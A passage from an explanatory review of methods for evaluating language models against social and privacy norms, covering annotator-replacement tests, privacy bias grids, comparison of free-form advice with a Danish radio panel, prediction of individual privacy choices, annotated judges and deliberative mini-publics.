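Norm researchers could use response sets to distinguish a group that is divided from one whose members think the answer depends on the circumstances. Annotators would have more work to do, but in the simulations, collecting both kinds of answer for 100 items was nearly as good as collecting response sets for every item. To record expectations instead of opinions, researchers would still have to ask annotators which answers the rest of the congregation would accept.

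### Can a model replace one of the annotators?

An accuracy of 80 per cent doesn't tell researchers whether a model is good enough to use in place of a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer:

1. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researchers leave out one person. On each item, they score the model and that person by how well each agrees with the remaining people.
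3. They calculate $\rho^f$, the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. They test whether $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the lower cost of using a model.
5. They repeat this for every person and correct for having run several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

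The five ratings of reading a novel in church were 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. If the researchers leave out the worker who answered 4, a model that answers 2 matches two of the remaining four workers and the excluded worker matches none, so the model does better. If they leave out a worker who answered 2, the model and that worker each match one of the remaining four, so they tie.

The test statistic for each person is

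$$t = \frac{(\rho^h-\rho^f)-\varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $s$ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. Suppose that on 100 items the model does better on 25, the worker does better on 20, and they tie on 55. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.80, $\rho^h$ is 0.75 and $s$ is about 0.67. With an allowance of 0.1, $t$ is −2.2, and the model wins at the usual 5 per cent level before the correction. With no allowance, $t$ is only −0.7, which is not significant. The allowance therefore decides the result here, and on a large enough set of items it would let a model pass even if it were slightly worse than the worker.

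Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting methods on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one combination of model and prompting method passed. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, both since superseded, did better than the open models. Some passes may be due to chance, because the correction for multiple testing covers the tests against different annotators but not the choice among several models and prompts.

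The main limitation for norms is that a model passes by resembling the panel, regardless of what the panel's answers measure. In the invented office, a model that called leaving at five acceptable would do at least as well as every employee on this item, even though the norm is to stay. In the imaginary town, a model that always approved of shoes indoors would tie with the majority and score higher than everyone else. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified version that takes minority opinions into account in subjective tasks. This would suit the town better but wouldn't help in the office.

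The test is better suited to its original purpose of deciding whether a model can do an annotator's job. A sociologist who would otherwise hire another worker to label posts can reasonably use a model that passes, provided the workers were asked the right question.

### Mapping a model's privacy judgements

*Privacy Bias in Language Models* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2026) addresses two things that a single score on a privacy benchmark doesn't show: which details of an information flow affect a model's answers, and whether the model would answer the same way if the question were worded differently. It uses "privacy bias" to mean how appropriate a model considers a flow, so "bias" here doesn't imply that the model is wrong.

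Their method varies the parameters of contextual integrity. For example, a fitness tracker might send its owner's heart rate to a doctor, the manufacturer or the police, with the owner's consent or for advertising. The model rates each flow from "strongly unacceptable" to "strongly acceptable". The researchers paraphrase the question and shuffle the order of the scale, then keep a rating only if the model gives it consistently enough. The ratings form a grid, so a reader can hold the sender and recipient fixed and see how the rating changes with the terms of the transfer.

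The privacy bias delta is the difference between the model's rating and the expected one. If $b(x)$ is the model's stable rating of flow $x$ and $e(x)$ is the expected value,

$$\Delta(x) = b(x) - e(x)$$

On a scale from −2 to 2, a model that rates a flow 1 when the expected value is −1.5 has a delta of 2.5, so it is much too permissive about that flow.

Paraphrasing the questions and reordering the scale changed the models' ratings considerably. This supports the warning in Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's earlier position paper that researchers often overlook prompt sensitivity. A benchmark that uses only one wording may partly measure the effect of that wording.

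The stable ratings also differed between models. GPT-4o-mini tended to accept flows in which a company stores information indefinitely or uses it for advertising, while Llama 3.1 8B rated them somewhat unacceptable. Both models accepted flows to which the owner had consented. The flows came from a 2018 survey by Apthorpe and co-authors, in which people rated indefinite storage and advertising as the least acceptable terms. GPT-4o-mini was therefore more permissive than Llama about the flows that people found least acceptable. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also found that ratings differed between larger and smaller versions of a model, and between a model and its compressed version, so developers need to test the version they will deploy.

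Keeping only stable ratings leaves gaps in the grid. If a model calls a flow acceptable in five wordings and unacceptable in five others, the grid shows no rating for that flow, although a user would still get one of those answers. The share of flows that fail the stability check is also a useful result, and researchers should report it alongside the grid.

Calculating the delta also requires an expected value. When Shvartzshnaider and Duddu applied their method to ConfAIde, they used its crowd averages, which they had criticised as a stand-in for norms. The grid is useful without expected values because it shows a hospital or a regulator which flows a model accepts, but someone still has to establish the norm to judge whether the model is right to accept them.

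### Comparing open-ended advice

People who ask a chatbot about a personal dilemma usually want to know what to do, and the best advice may not be among a benchmark's options. In *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) compare free-form advice instead. They collected 3,023 dilemmas from *Sara og Monopolet*, a popular Danish radio programme on which guests, usually three, discuss problems that listeners send in. In one, a woman has learned that her partner, Finn, sees his ex-girlfriend Pia without telling her. She doesn't want to forbid him from seeing Pia, but the secrecy bothers her.

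A language model, gpt-oss-120b, extracts every suggestion from the panel's discussion and from the tested model's reply, and records whether the speaker advised for or against it. A second model, Gemma 3 27B, then identifies which suggestions match. Two suggestions match only if they describe the same actions in the same order, under the same conditions and involving the same people, regardless of the reasons given.

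Let $A$ be the matched pairs on which the panel and the model take the same side, and $C$ the matched pairs on which they take opposite sides. The two measures are

$$\text{stated agreement} = \frac{|A|}{|S_{\text{model}}|+|S_{\text{panel}}|}, \qquad \text{explicit agreement} = \frac{|A|}{|A|+|C|}$$

where $S_{\text{model}}$ and $S_{\text{panel}}$ are all the suggestions each side made. Suppose the panel advises the woman to tell Finn how she feels and to meet Pia, and advises against demanding that he stop seeing her. A model also suggests telling Finn, but it recommends the demand, and adds couples therapy and keeping a diary. One matched pair agrees and one conflicts, so stated agreement is 1/7, or 0.14, and explicit agreement is 1/2.

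Stated agreement is hard to interpret because it can't normally reach 1. If the panel and the model made the same three suggestions, stated agreement would be 3/(3 + 3) = 0.5. Doubling the numerator would fix this. Kostiuk and colleagues use the average of the two measures as an overall score, which is only 0.75 for a perfect match without that correction.

Long replies also lower the score. The panels made about eight suggestions per dilemma on average. A model that made five suggestions, three of which agreed with a panel's eight, would have a stated agreement of 3/13, or 0.23. If it added ten harmless suggestions that the panel never mentioned, its stated agreement would fall to 3/23, or 0.13. Explicit agreement ignores unmatched suggestions, but a single match can be enough for a perfect score.

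Of the six models tested, Mistral Small 3.2 agreed with the panels most, ahead of much larger systems including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Agreement was higher on some topics, such as shared housing and conflicts between neighbours. Mistral Small may have scored highest because it has a better grasp of Danish norms, but the number of suggestions in each model's replies could also have affected the result.

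The scores also depend on the automatic extraction and matching. Human annotators checked samples of both steps, but Gemma 3 27B did the matching and was also one of the six models tested. Repeating the matching with another company's model would show whether the ranking depends on the choice of matcher.

Kostiuk and colleagues acknowledge that the producers may choose entertaining dilemmas over typical ones, and that the guests, many of them celebrities or politicians, may avoid controversial opinions on air. This caution could bring their advice closer to what Danes expect of one another, since people tend to give socially acceptable answers in public. But three guests are a small sample, and advice can depart from a norm on purpose. For example, a panel might tell someone to skip a family gathering precisely because everyone expects them to go.

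### Predicting one person's privacy choices

The average person's privacy preferences may be a poor guide for an assistant that works for one user. In *PrivacySim* (2026), Flemings and Annavaram tested whether models can predict individual choices. They took 200 people from each of five published surveys about sharing data with chatbots and other AI systems. Models received some combination of a person's demographics, experience with AI and general attitudes to privacy, then predicted that person's answers to seven or ten questions. One question asked how often the person tells chatbots their name, phone number or similar details.

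A prediction counted as correct if it was within 15 per cent of the scale's range. This required an exact match on four- and five-point scales, and a difference of no more than 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 40.4 per cent of answers right, compared with roughly 23 per cent for random guessing.

Information about a person's experience and attitudes raised the models' average accuracy only a little, from 35.3 to 38.6 per cent. Attitudes alone were often less useful than experience alone, probably because many people who say they worry about privacy share their data anyway. Larger models and more reasoning made almost no difference. People with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to predict, and Flemings and Annavaram suspect that the models overestimated how relaxed these people would be about sharing data.

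The score of 40.4 per cent somewhat understates the quality of the predictions, because near misses on the short scales earn no credit and people answer inconsistently, which keeps the highest achievable score below 100 per cent. Even so, the predictions are too inaccurate to replace asking the user.

Fawaz and co-authors built descriptions of people from their earlier privacy decisions and used these descriptions to predict new decisions. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* also uses a user's past decisions. Li and co-authors instead tested whether simulated participants match a whole population's answers, which a model can do without predicting any individual correctly.

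Predicting what people will do does not measure alignment with a norm. A model that correctly predicts that someone will post a friend's medical news online has learned about that person's habits, but the friend may still have good reason to object.

### Giving a judge the annotators' reasons

A majority label doesn't record why annotators chose it, so it is little help in judging a new response that nobody has rated. In *PrivacyAlign*, 599 annotators compared pairs of messages that AI agents had written for the same task. They marked whether each message leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, and explained their answers. When a language model later judges a new message for that task, its prompt includes the two original messages with each annotator's labels and explanations.

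The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, averaged over four judges: two Gemini 3.1 models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

| Comparison | Leaks | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges, without annotations | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Two judges, with annotations | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Judge and researchers' labels, without annotations | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Judge and researchers' labels, with annotations of the other message | 0.54 | 0.37 |
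| Annotators' majority and researchers' labels | 0.62 | 0.39 |

Higher agreement between judges is weak evidence that they became more accurate, because they all read the same comments. If the annotators had missed a leak, the judges might have agreed more closely and still been wrong. The comparison with the researchers' own labels is more informative. On leaks, all four judges agreed more with those labels after seeing annotations of the other message in the pair. But this check covered only 60 messages, and if leaks and non-leaks were equally common, a kappa around 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.11.

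Annotators' majority labels still matched the researchers' labels on leaks better than the judges' labels did. The judges are useful because they can rate messages that no annotator has seen, including those a model writes during training. The team used judges of this kind to train Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small open model. The share of its messages that neither leaked anything nor left out anything necessary rose from 19.1 to 32.6 per cent. With the same ordinary prompt, the share for GPT-5.5 was 63.2 per cent.

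This approach records disagreement among the annotators in their comments, but the judge then resolves it. The team tells the judge to treat the annotations as guidance and use its own judgement, so if two annotators think a diagnosis belongs in an email and a third doesn't, the judge decides which view prevails. The annotators also gave their own views of what was sensitive and were not asked to report a particular group's norms, though their explanations may mention what a colleague or patient would expect.

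### Letting people deliberate first

Surveys often record what people think after considering a question for a few seconds. Susser and Bonotti (2024) propose "privacy mini-publics" as a way to understand the norms that govern information. A mini-public is a small group of ordinary people, usually chosen to reflect the wider population, who hear evidence and discuss an issue before reaching conclusions. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest deliberation among experts, which would give the public a smaller role.

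Deliberation could help most where people judge a practice quickly without considering its purpose. Patients who dislike disease reporting might change their minds after hearing how it stops an outbreak, or they might accept it but object to including patients' names. Researchers could score a model against the conclusions people reach after deliberating, and against the conditions and reasons they give.

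However, discussion can change the norm it is supposed to reveal. If the employees in the invented office discussed leaving at five, they would learn that most of them don't mind, and would probably conclude that anyone may leave then. A mini-public is therefore better suited to deciding which norms people would endorse after reflection than to recording the norms they currently follow.

Nobody seems to have scored a language model against a mini-public's conclusions yet. A trial of this measure would need at least two groups to consider the same cases separately, because one group's verdict could depend on which experts it heard or who dominated the discussion.
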